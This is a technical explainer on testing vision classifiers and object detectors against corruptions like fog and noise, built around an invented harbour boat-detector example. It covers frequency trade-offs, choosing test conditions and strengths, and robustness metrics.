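If a model does badly on a noise test, its developers can easily remedy this by adding noise to the training pictures. Yin and colleagues did this with noise of random strength, up to σ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They compared the resulting model with three others: an ordinary one, one that had gone through adversarial training, which uses pictures that an attack has altered to make the model fail, and one trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of picture changes. They removed brightness and contrast from AutoAugment because the test included both.

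The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each model classified correctly, averaged over the five levels of severity.

| Change to the test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
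| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 changes | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Training on noise worked very well against noise but made the model much worse in fog. The average score still rose from 77% to 83%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have called the training an improvement. If the farm vehicle's engineers train its detector until it passes a noise test, they may make it worse at detecting things in the morning mist where it has to work.

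The model's gain on snow shows that "weather" is too broad a category for this purpose. The model probably improved there because simulated snow is mostly small bright flecks, which resemble noise more than fog does.

Averages over five severities also hide how much accuracy can fall. The detailed figures come from the earlier experiment that prompted the work on frequencies, reported in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). On the most severe contrast change, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, and noise training cut it to 19.36%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. In the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.58% to 44.17% with adversarial training and to 38.01% with noise training. In the lightest fog, noise training lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so a test in light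 fog alone would have shown little of the problem.

Adversarial training has effects like those of noise training, even though an attacker's changes are not random. Ford and colleagues explain the link with a formula for a linear classifier, which divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary. If noise of strength σ makes such a classifier wrong 1% of the time on a given picture, the nearest picture it gets wrong is 2.33σ away, measured across all the pixel values together. For σ = 0.1 that is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away. Neural networks are not linear, but the attacks found errors at roughly the distances the formula predicts. Training that pushes the nearest errors further away should therefore also help against noise, and it did in the experiments.

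Yin and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. Training with noise raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%, but lowered it from 57% to 47% on images with fog and from 44% to 36% on images with altered contrast.

How much accuracy noise training loses in fog can depend on the file format. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on pictures they corrupted in memory and on the published versions of the same corruptions, which are JPEG files. In the most severe fog, noise training lowered accuracy by 11 points in memory and by less than 3 points on the JPEG files. With the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained model scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although a person can hardly tell the pictures apart. Because JPEG compression may affect the result more than fog does, a tester should save the perturbed pictures in the format the vehicle's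 camera uses, or uncompressed if the camera doesn't compress them.

### Evidence that frequency matters

Noise training helps against changes that are mostly fine and hurts against some that are mostly coarse, but this doesn't yet show that frequency is the cause. To test whether it is, Yin and colleagues added one stripe pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures and measured each model's error rate. They used every pattern from the coarsest to the finest, all at the same overall strength, which changed a typical pixel by about an eighth of the brightness range. They plotted the error rates as a "Fourier heat map", with the coarsest patterns in the middle.

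The ordinary model made many errors with all but the coarsest patterns. Noise training and adversarial training both made the model far more tolerant of fine patterns and slightly less tolerant of the very coarsest. The effect at the coarse end looks subtle on the heat map, but it was clearer in a further test with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, where the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two. The noise-trained and adversarially trained models did far better than the ordinary one when the noise was confined to the highest frequencies.

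They also put a filter in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier to remove fine patterns (high frequencies), so it had to work with the coarse ones. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on one kind of blur and from 68% to 74% on shot noise, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast changes. This is better evidence than the heat maps, because the filter reproduces the trade-off without any noise in training.

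The opposite filter, which removes coarse patterns, gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, it made the classifier worse on every corruption, especially the high-frequency ones. On ImageNet, a mild version raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on contrast changes. Both gains fit the explanation, since a model that depends less on coarse patterns should lose less accuracy when fog disturbs them.

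Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found a similar trade-off with a different method. They trained ImageNet classifiers with a penalty on abrupt changes in the output of the network's first layer. The classifiers then did better on all the high-frequency corruptions but worse on brightness, contrast and fog. Their error on clean pictures also rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. The researchers therefore trained one model for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones, and averaged the two models' predictions.

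### Noise with the frequencies of fog

If fog is mostly a coarse change, a tester might try to imitate it with coarse noise, which would need neither a distance map nor a haze colour. Yin and colleagues ran an experiment directly relevant to this idea.

They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each stripe pattern in a typical CIFAR-10 picture. They then created "fog noise" by giving each pattern a random strength, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread that matches the typical size of fog's change to that pattern. Fog noise therefore has the same frequencies as fog but doesn't depend on the picture. Finally, they trained a classifier on pictures with fog noise and tested it on the fog corruption.

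| Severity of the fog | Ordinary training | Training with fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Training with fog noise made the classifier worse in fog at every severity, by 28 points at the highest. It also made the classifier more tolerant of coarse stripe patterns, so a tester who used coarse stripes as a substitute for fog would have preferred the classifier that was worse in fog.

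Yin and colleagues suggest the cause is that most of the information in a photograph is coarse. A model trained with fine noise can learn to ignore fine patterns without losing much. Ignoring coarse patterns would lose far more, so training with coarse noise interferes with the information a model needs most.

Fog noise and the fog corruption also differ in how they affect contrast. Fog noise adds random blotches to a picture but leaves the picture's own contrast unchanged. The fog corruption also rescales the brightness, so the objects fade. How much it changes each pixel depends on the pixel's original value. A list of frequency strengths doesn't record this dependence, so matching frequencies leaves it out.

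Results from Saikia and colleagues support this second reading. They varied the contrast of the training pictures to prepare a model for low-frequency changes, and the model became more robust to such changes. Contrast changes and fog noise are both mostly low-frequency, but only contrast changes fade the objects. The two experiments used different data and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

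Real haze depends on the scene even more than the fog corruption does, since its effect also varies with distance.

### Where the explanation falls short

The ordinary classifier in these experiments was 90% accurate in fog but only 54% accurate on impulse noise. The opposite pattern, in which a classifier withstands noise but fails in fog, appeared after noise training or adversarial training. The results show that a good score on noise doesn't imply a good score on fog, especially when developers have trained the model with noise. They don't show that fog is generally harder than noise, which would depend on how much of each the tester used.

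The trade-off can also be avoided. AutoAugment improved accuracy on fog, contrast and all the kinds of noise in the CIFAR-10 test, and it made the classifier worse on only one of the 15 changes, pixelation. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added stripe patterns of all frequencies to another varied training mixture, AugMix, and the average error on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. On a related set with 100 classes, accuracy rose markedly under several severe noise and digital corruptions, with substantial losses only on contrast changes and impulse noise. The loss on impulse noise is surprising, since training on stripes of every frequency might have been expected to help with it. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to stripes reliably indicates robustness to corruptions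 made up mostly of the same stripes, and the fog-noise experiment suggests that it doesn't.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ran a broader test in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, comparing 48 ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their training. They measured how much accuracy each model kept when a filter left only the coarse patterns in an image, or only the fine ones. Across all 48 models, reliance on coarse patterns had no meaningful correlation with robustness. Some ability to use fine patterns was associated with better robustness, the opposite of what many researchers had hoped for when they trained models to prefer coarse ones.

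This result means that one cannot infer a model's general robustness from the frequencies it uses. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about noise and fog, because Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over many corruptions and some naturally difficult photographs. If a model improved on noise and got worse by the same amount on fog, the average would not change. They also found that adversarially trained models often followed a different trend from the rest, so an explanation based largely on models trained with noise or attacks may not apply to models trained in other ways.

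Training a classifier to depend less on fine detail sometimes reduces its resistance to noise instead of increasing it. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a classifier trained to respond the same way to a picture and its blurred copy, which should make it depend less on fine detail. Its performance on noise fell by 1.91%. According to the paper, the method may suppress fine detail that the classifier still needed to tell some classes apart.

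### Newer models, and detectors

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) extended the frequency account beyond small pictures of everyday objects. They studied classifiers for images where texture matters more than outline, such as those of tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test pictures to see how much accuracy depended on it. The classifiers relied heavily on a few of the coarsest bands, which tend to carry shading and camera effects, although finer bands were better indicators of the right answer.

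The mildest level of the fog corruption reduced accuracy on these tasks by as much as 70%, while the mildest Gaussian blur, a high-frequency change, made little difference. Nobody had trained these models with noise, so a model can come to depend on coarse patterns simply because they offer an easy shortcut in its training data. Mild fog barely affected a CIFAR-10 classifier in the same study, so a developer can't infer the effect of fog on one task from its effect on another.

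Removing some of the coarsest bands from both the training and test pictures improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%, but not to the level for clear pictures. Şirin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to fog also damaging fine patterns, which the retrained models relied on more. That agrees with the haze equation, in which every pattern fades by the same factor.

They also tested large models pretrained on huge picture collections, this time on recognising types of ground. DINOv2, with 86 million parameters, still depended somewhat too much on coarse patterns. A much larger successor, DINOv3, largely avoided the problem. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, depended on the coarsest patterns so strongly that its accuracy dropped sharply without them. A model's size and pretraining are therefore not enough to tell whether it depends too much on coarse patterns, so it is worth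 checking the particular model a detector is built on.

There is less evidence for detectors. Şirin and colleagues leave detection to future work. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) cites the 2019 study for the frequency explanation, along with the later finding that several such explanations fail in large comparisons. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) draws its Fourier heat maps for CIFAR-10 and leaves larger images to future work.

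Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, studied detectors, though not their use of frequencies. They tested six detectors that find objects described in words, mainly on pictures with pixelation, air turbulence or motion blur. Detectors with similar backbones (the part of the network that turns pixels into features) lost a similar share of their score, even when the rest of the design differed. Pathak and colleagues report a similar trend for simulated fog. Many detectors take their backbone from a classifier. If the backbone largely determines how a detector copes with damaged pictures, weaknesses found in classifiers may well carry over to detectors that share their backbones.

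One reason for doubt is the size of the objects. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the object usually fills much of the frame, so its outline is among the coarsest patterns. A person on the far side of a field may be 12 pixels wide in a picture 640 pixels wide. Light and dark stripes, each as wide as that person, would repeat about 27 times across the picture, so the person's outline is a fairly fine pattern. A detector could therefore depend on different frequencies for near and distant people, and a classifier's heat map wouldn't show this. Haze reduces the distant person's contrast whichever frequencies the detector uses.

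## How are the conditions and their strengths chosen?

A list of tests starts with a written description of the place where the detector will work. For example, a camera on a mast might watch the entrance to a small harbour so that its detector can give a warning whenever a boat comes in. The detector has to find boats at least 5 m long, 50 to 500 m away, by day and night, all year round. A tester can't simulate "all year round", so somebody has to turn it into amounts of fog, rain and light.

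### From a description to numbers

Engineers of driverless vehicles can use ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), for this step. It specifies how to describe an operational design domain, which it divides into scenery, environmental conditions and moving things such as traffic. The environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, particles in the air and light. Internal aspects of the vehicle are in a separate annex, so a tester who copies the main headings still has to add the camera's limits, such as its longest exposure and how often somebody cleans the lens.

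An earlier British specification, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), has units and bands that a harbour can borrow:

| Condition | Unit | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm per hour | light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100 |
| Snow | visibility | light above 1 km, moderate from 1 km to 500 m, heavy below 500 m |
| Fog | metres of air that cut a beam of light to 5% | none |
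| Light | lux | day above 2,000, night below 1 |

The unit for fog matches the 5% definition of visibility, so a tester can use such readings directly in the haze formula.

One of BSI's examples is an off-road trial of an automated vehicle in a London park. The vehicle's design domain allowed wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm per hour, and light or moderate snow. The vehicle was designed for conditions within these limits, but the weather may well exceed them. ISO 34503 therefore separates the design domain from the "target operational domain", the conditions the vehicle will actually meet. If the harbour's engineers exclude thick fog from the design domain, thick fog will still occur, and the system has to detect that it can no longer see. The standard calls for test scenarios both inside and outside the design domain.

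Weather records show how often each condition occurs. The table gives a year of invented hourly visibility readings from the harbour, and how much light reaches the camera from a boat 500 m away.

| Visibility | Hours in the year | Share of the year | Transmission at 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 km | 8,030 | 91.7% | above 0.69 |
| 2 to 4 km | 390 | 4.5% | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| 1 to 2 km | 190 | 2.2% | 0.22 to 0.47 |
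| 500 m to 1 km | 90 | 1.0% | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| 250 to 500 m | 45 | 0.5% | 0.002 to 0.05 |
| below 250 m | 15 | 0.2% | below 0.002 |

The tester runs the same number of images at each strength, however rare, then uses the hours each strength occurs to estimate how many boats the detector would miss in a year. These hours are only a rough guide, because fewer small boats go out in fog and missing one then matters more.

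Weather records also have gaps. An hourly reading can miss a fog bank that passes in ten minutes, and the nearest station may be at an inland airport. BSI requires anyone who states a rainfall limit to give the time and area over which they averaged the rainfall, since rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres.

### A checklist of what can go wrong

A weather record contains only what the station measures, so it leaves out conditions such as salt on the lens or a quay lamp reflected in the water. For conditions like these, *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) borrows hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) from safety engineering. Engineers using HAZOP go through a system part by part and ask how each part could deviate from what they expect.

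The first step was to model how information about a scene reaches a vision program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and enters the camera, where the optics and then the electronics turn it into data for the program. This model gave seven "locations": light sources, medium, single objects, groups of objects, optics, electronics and algorithm.

Next, the team listed the properties that describe each location, 52 in all. The medium has five: transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

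They then combined every property with every one of 17 guide words. Some are standard in any HAZOP, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". The team added others for space and time, such as "close" and "faster". For each of the 884 combinations, experts wrote down what it could mean, what would follow, and what hazard that would create for a vision program. Three of their entries, slightly shortened, show the pattern:

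| Location and property | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | more | the light is stronger than expected | lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects, positions | spatial periodic | similar objects stand in a regular pattern | the program confuses them |
| Electronics, exposure | less | the exposure is shorter than expected | dark areas lose detail |

The work took a year, with at least three of the four authors covering each location, and produced 947 entries. For the harbour, "medium, particles, more" gives fog, and "medium, particles, spatial aperiodic" gives a fog bank that hides one boat but not the next. A tester who had looked only at the weather record might not have thought of the fog bank. The method still can't list a hazard that none of the people using it thinks of.

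The list covers any vision program, so users have to narrow it to their own task. As a trial, six experts did this for stereo matching, the calculation of distance from two cameras. They dropped 552 entries as irrelevant and 106 that nobody could check from images alone, which left 289. They then looked for these hazards in three well-known test sets. The two sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57 of them. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. Most of the hazards they found involved too much or too little light, plain surfaces, or objects hiding one another. All three sets lacked many of the hazards caused by fog and other media, by several light sources acting together, and by the sensor.

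Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the hazards made the task harder. They outlined the hazardous areas in the images and ran six stereo matching programs, none of which was a detector. In every combination of program and test set, the error rate was 5% to 123% higher inside the outlines than in the image as a whole. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. KITTI's results are less reliable because its laser scanner often failed in the places the experts marked. The experiment shows that experts with a checklist can identify difficult places. Because it tested only hazards the experts had listed and found, it can't show that the checklist is complete.

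The list later grew to 1,470 entries. In *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) describes how he and others also used it to plan WildDash, a set of road scenes from around the world for testing segmentation models. They chose scenes that contained particular hazards so they could calculate how much each hazard lowered a model's score.

Testers still need the domain description as well as the checklist, because nearly everything is a hazard somewhere. When another group compared 50 ready-made image changes from two software collections with the checklist, 45 matched a hazard on it. For the harbour, testers can rule out volcanic ash only by using the domain description.

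### How strong is too strong?

In thick enough fog, the boat vanishes from the image but its label stays, so each perturbation needs an upper limit.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed to take the limit from human sight. If a change to an image makes no difference to people, it should make none to the program either. Their procedure has three steps:

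1. Use research on human vision to find a type of change that people tolerate, such as noise.
2. Write the change as a formula with an adjustable strength.
3. Raise the strength until a measure of image quality, designed to imitate human vision, indicates that people would notice or be affected.

They tried it on the YOLOv4 detector with a single street photograph. By their quality measure, Gaussian noise stays invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector mistook a street sign for a traffic light. It also found a car it had missed in the original, which counts as a failure too because they require the detections to stay the same.

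One photograph can show that a detector is sensitive, but not how often it fails. The limit also looks wrong. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as the numbers suggest, a variance of 0.067 means σ = 0.26, which is level four of the five in the standard noise test, and anyone would see noise that strong. The noise that disrupted the detector had σ = 0.03, well below level one, so the result doesn't depend on the limit. But the apparent error is a good reason to set the limit by asking people whether they can see the noise instead of using a formula.

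The same group did so in a larger study of classifiers, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022). About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, at strengths from barely visible to overwhelming. They used a standard image-quality formula to measure strength as the share of the original's visual information that was lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). People's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals at 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast.

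ImageNet-C's five fixed strengths did not match these limits. Even at their strongest, its noise, frost and defocus were weaker than what people could tolerate, while its brightness changes exceeded it.

Hu and colleagues then required that a classifier be no less accurate on pictures changed within the human limit than on the originals. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met this requirement with 95% confidence, but the pass mark was out of reach. ResNet-50, for example, was 99.5% accurate on the originals. Given the uncertainty reported for its noise test, it would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy pictures, which is more than 100%. The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative. ResNet-50 lost less than half a point with noise, while the worst of the classifiers for small CIFAR-10 pictures lost eight points with changed contrast. A tester who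 borrows the method should state in advance how large a drop is acceptable.

They also defined the method for detectors but left trying it to future work. For a detector, the limit would have to apply to each object, because their measure gives a single value for the whole picture. A boat 500 m away may fill only 120 pixels, so fog could hide it with little effect on that value. The tester could show people the harbour picture with increasingly strong fog and record the strength at which most of them can no longer point to the boat.

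### Is human sight the right standard?

People and networks find different things hard. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image change. No classifier matched people over the whole range of strengths, although a few did slightly better at particular strengths. A limit based on human performance can therefore be too strict for a network in some cases and too lenient in others. Limiting people to a fifth of a second per image makes the comparison with a network fair, but it doesn't reflect the work of a harbour watchman, who can study a grey smudge for a minute and use binoculars.

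A camera can also record differences that people can't see. Suppose the boat is darker than the water behind it by 0.20, and both the water and the haze have a brightness of 0.80. If a watchman needs a difference of 5% of the background's brightness, which is 0.04, he can't see the boat from 500 m away once the visibility drops below about 930 m. If the camera's noise is 0.01 per pixel, averaging over the boat's 120 pixels reduces it to about 0.0009. Software that needs a difference five times that large would lose the boat only when the visibility drops below about 400 m. This calculation ignores waves, which would make the software's task harder, so its real limit is probably between 400 and 930 m.

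The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to human sight as a limit on what a machine can do. Human sight remains a good way to check labels, because if people can still see the boat, there's no doubt that the image shows it. The harbour's tester can therefore treat the boat at 500 m in three ways:

- Above 930 m of visibility, people can see the boat, and a miss counts as a failure.
- Between 400 and 930 m, the image may still contain enough information, so the tester reports these results separately.
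- Below 400 m, the right output is a warning that the camera can't see that far.

Zendel calls the images in the last group negative test cases, for which the correct response is to report failure. Without them, a program that guesses can score higher than one that reports failure, but never lower.

The tester shouldn't discard these images and report only the rest. In the invented record, visibility is below 500 m for 60 hours a year, and the harbour master needs to know that the camera can't monitor the far end of the entrance for most of that time. If that's unacceptable, the harbour needs radar, because the choice of test limit doesn't affect what the camera can detect.

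### Shortening the list

A checklist and a weather record can easily yield 30 conditions, many of which affect the detector in much the same way. If mist and smoke make it miss the same boats, testing one of them may be enough.

Comparing the boats a detector misses under two conditions shows whether the conditions need separate tests. Suppose the detector misses 40 boats in simulated mist and 36 in simulated smoke, and 32 of these are the same boats. It misses 44 different boats, so the overlap is 32/44, or 73%. If salt on the lens makes it miss 15 boats, six of which it also misses in mist, the overlap with mist is only 6/49, or 12%, so salt needs its own test.

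*Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) describes a more elaborate version, with its own overlap score, for a detector of road traffic in simulated city and motorway scenes. It started with nine conditions: fog, rain, drops on the windscreen and six kinds of faulty camera pixels. At the lowest threshold for merging, three were left. Fog represented both fog and rain, one kind of pixel fault represented all six, and the drops remained a separate condition.

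To test this choice, the researchers trained one detector on images with all nine conditions at every strength, and another on images with only the three representatives, each in the range of strengths where it did the most harm. The second detector was trained on about a fifteenth as many images. When tested on all nine conditions, the two detectors differed by less than one percentage point in average precision.

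This is good evidence that the dropped conditions were redundant for that detector, but six of the nine were variants of one fault, so most of the saving was easy to find. The merging of fog and rain is more interesting but less certain, because the simulated rain was heavy enough to cut visibility to between 300 and 100 m, which makes it a kind of fog. Lighter rain, or rain that leaves reflections on the ground, might cause quite different mistakes. Overlap also depends on the scene. Drops on the windscreen and faulty pixel columns had an overlap score of 0.38 on the motorway and zero in the city.

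The comparison has to use the detector's own mistakes, because conditions that look alike to people may affect a network differently. Shen and colleagues found that different kinds of noise affected people similarly but networks differently. A tester should also repeat the comparison after retraining the detector, because training on fog, for example, may fix only one of two problems that used to occur together.

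### Spacing the strengths

The road study also shows how the spacing of strengths can mislead. It tested fog in equal steps of 30 m, from 200 m of visibility down to 20 m, and found the steepest loss between 50 and 20 m. But the fog also thickens most over that step. The attenuation coefficient β rises by 0.003 per metre from 200 to 170 m and by 0.09 from 50 to 20 m, about 34 times as much. Almost any detector would probably have shown its largest loss over the last step.

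Halving the visibility each time avoids this, because each step then doubles β. For the harbour, that gives 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 m. If the score drops sharply from one of these to the next, the tester can also test visibilities between them.

### Testing conditions together

Fog often comes at dawn and rain often comes with wind, so the tester must also test combinations of conditions. Six conditions, each absent or present at one of four strengths, make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At 200 images per combination, the test needs over three million images.

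Software testers often solve this problem with pairwise testing, which assumes that most failures need at most two causes. They choose runs so that every pair of settings occurs at least once. With six conditions at five settings each, 25 runs are enough. This works less well for images because an average run includes nearly five of the six conditions. The boat may vanish under fog, rain, salt and blur together, and the tester then learns nothing about any one pair.

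It's clearer to apply two conditions at a time and leave the other four out. Six conditions make 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of strengths, so this takes 240 runs. The tester can exclude impossible pairs, such as glare from the sun at night.

The road study used still fewer runs, six in all. It paired its three representative conditions, but combined only mild with mild and strong with strong. All the detectors compared did much worse with two conditions than with one, including one trained on pairs, which did best. Matching the strengths saves work, but it leaves out cases such as thick fog with a few drops on the lens.

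Neither method accounts for how often a combination occurs. To include this, the tester can draw hours at random from the weather record and simulate the fog, rain, wind and light of each hour together. These runs estimate the detector's performance in an ordinary year. Testing pairs of conditions is still useful because it can reveal failures in weather that may not occur in such a year.

### A test list for the harbour

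The harbour's tester can now write the list. The camera faces west and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds. The local details in the table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Condition | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | visibility from 2,000 to 250 m | visibility is below 2 km for 340 hours a year |
| Low light | 2,000 to 1 lux | boats return at dusk, and quay lamps keep the entrance above 1 lux at night |
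| Rain | 2.5 to 50 mm per hour, averaged over a minute | the heaviest minute in ten years of records reached 46 mm per hour |
| Salt and drops on the lens | 1% to 20% of the lens covered | onshore wind carries spray to the mast, and photographs taken before the monthly cleaning show up to 15% covered |
| Low sun | 2° to 15° above the horizon, within 20° of the camera's direction | the camera looks into the sunset, when many boats come in |
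| Swaying mast | turning at 1° to 10° per second | a sensor on the mast recorded up to 8° per second in a gale |

Most of the ranges extend slightly beyond the conditions recorded at the harbour, so the tests cover the edge of the domain and conditions just outside it. When the camera sways at 10° per second, it turns 0.2° during one exposure, which blurs the image over about 7 pixels. A boat 500 m away is only 20 pixels long, so this blur could matter as much as fog.

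The table omits smoke because its failures overlapped with those of fog, and snow because it falls for only a few hours a year. Rain stays in the table, despite the road study, until the tester has compared it with fog on the harbour's own detector.

Waves are missing for a different reason. They were high on the checklist, since a wave can hide a low hull and a whitecap can look like a small boat. But adding a wave that hides the hull to a calm-water picture changes which part of the boat is visible, so the original bounding box no longer fits and the boat has to be relabelled. Testing with waves therefore requires filming the harbour on rough days and labelling the boats by hand.

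## How is the point of failure measured, and how can the two tests be compared fairly?

The harbour's tester runs the detector on the same pictures at each strength of fog and plots its score against fog strength to get a degradation curve. The table gives invented curves for two detectors, with scores as average precision in per cent.

| Detector | Clear air | 2,000 m visibility | 1,000 m | 500 m | 250 m |
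|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| B | 60 | 59 | 55 | 36 | 10 |

A is better down to 1,000 m, and B is better at 500 m and below. With many detectors and conditions, testers usually reduce each curve to a single number, and their choice of number can change which detector comes out ahead:

| Summary of the fog results | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the four fog strengths | 43 | 40 |
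| That mean as a share of the clear-air score | 54% | 67% |
| Worst score | 6 | 10 |
| Mean weighted by hours in the weather record | 62 | 52 |

Michaelis and colleagues defined the mean and the share for detectors:

mean performance under corruption (mPC) = average score over all corruptions and severities

relative performance under corruption (rPC) = mPC / score on clean images

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) uses both mPC and rPC. It warns that a higher mPC doesn't prove greater robustness, since a detector with a high score in clear air can lose much of it and still have the higher mean, as detector A does. A detector that scores only 10% in both clear air and fog has an rPC of 100%, so a high rPC doesn't prove that a detector is useful. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but ask for the clean score and rPC as well, which seems the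 best policy.

Other summaries describe the shape of the curve. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, includes the slope of the error and a "first drop", the relative rise in error at the mildest strength. If error is 100 minus the score, A's error rises from 20 to 24, a first drop of 20%, and B's rises from 40 to 41, a first drop of 2.5%. The same loss in score gives a better detector a larger first drop, because its initial error is smaller.

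For the harbour, the mean weighted by hours is the most useful of these numbers. It is calculated at the foggy end of each visibility band and leaves out the 15 hours a year below 250 m. The harbour master should still look at the curves, because they show that B is the better detector in thick fog.

### What the averages leave out

An unweighted mean depends on which strengths the tester chose. Shen and colleagues measured how much of the range of visible damage, from none to total, the five levels of ImageNet-C cover. For the nine corruptions they compared, the levels covered between 33% and 59% of the range. Almost all the Gaussian noise pictures fell in the more damaged half. One classifier therefore beat another on ImageNet-C's noise but lost to it when Shen and colleagues tested the whole range and took the area under a smooth curve. They weighted all degrees of damage equally, but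 note that a tester could give heavy snow more weight for a system that will work in the Arctic.

A worst-case score uses a detector's lowest result instead of an average. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports tests of 61 detectors and measures generalization by the lowest mAP over all corruptions at one severity. At severity 3, every detector scored very low on this measure. The detectors did reasonably well on most corruptions, though clearly worse than on clean images, but they failed almost completely on a few, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. The paper keeps those few in the measure because they are realistic.

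A worst-case score can reveal a severe failure that an average would hide. But nobody has matched severity 3 of motion blur to severity 3 of JPEG compression, so the lowest score may only identify the corruption whose designer chose the harshest settings. The harbour's tester can use a worst-case score more safely, because conditions at the harbour set the limits of the test list.

The score also depends on what the detector's output is compared with. NRTK's haze demonstration compares a YOLOv11 detector's output on hazy versions of a drone photograph with its output on the clear one, not with human labels, so mAP starts at 100% by definition. It fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. For motorcycles it reached zero at about 0.5, but the detector had found only one motorcycle, so that drop reflects the loss of a single object.

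This method needs no labels and isolates the effect of the haze. However, it leaves out every object the detector missed in clear air, and it counts improvements as errors, for example when haze removes a false alarm. The harbour's tester has labels and should use them.

### The strength at which a detector first fails

Pettersen and Zhu object to fixed severity levels because a benchmark with five levels can estimate how often a detector fails at each level, but can't locate the strength up to which the detector still works. They therefore increase the strength of a simulated condition from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and record the lowest strength at which the output changes, which they call the first failure coefficient. The output counts as changed if the detector gives a different class or if the new box overlaps too little with the box on the original picture. The detector's score for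 that condition is the average coefficient over all pictures.

The study tested four detectors on 100 pictures, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The software simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness. Averaged over all seven conditions, the first failure came at 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% for YOLOv11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2. YOLOv11s is newer than YOLOv5s but failed earlier in snow (15.1% against 19.3%) and slightly earlier in shadow.

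Pettersen and Zhu conclude that one can expect Faster R-CNN to fail in fog above 70%, the average strength at which it first failed. An average is a poor safety limit because the detector fails on many pictures well below it. They report a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog. If Faster R-CNN's failures had a similar spread and followed a normal distribution, it would fail on about one picture in six before the fog reached 45%. Pettersen and Zhu themselves suggest taking the standard deviation into account. A more direct limit would be the strength at which the detector has failed on, say, 1% of pictures, but finding it would take far more than 100 pictures.

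The spread also affects comparisons between detectors. In fog, YOLOv11s averaged 61.1% and YOLOv5s averaged 59%. With 100 pictures and a standard deviation near 25, each average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 2.1-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

Another weakness is that the study uses only one object per picture, the one the detector recognises best. If two cars have almost equal confidence scores, light fog could swap their order, and the method would count that as a failure even though the detector still finds both cars. The test would also rarely include small, distant objects, which fog hides first. Finally, the reference is the detector's own output on the clean picture, so the method doesn't penalise a detector that consistently calls a van a bus.

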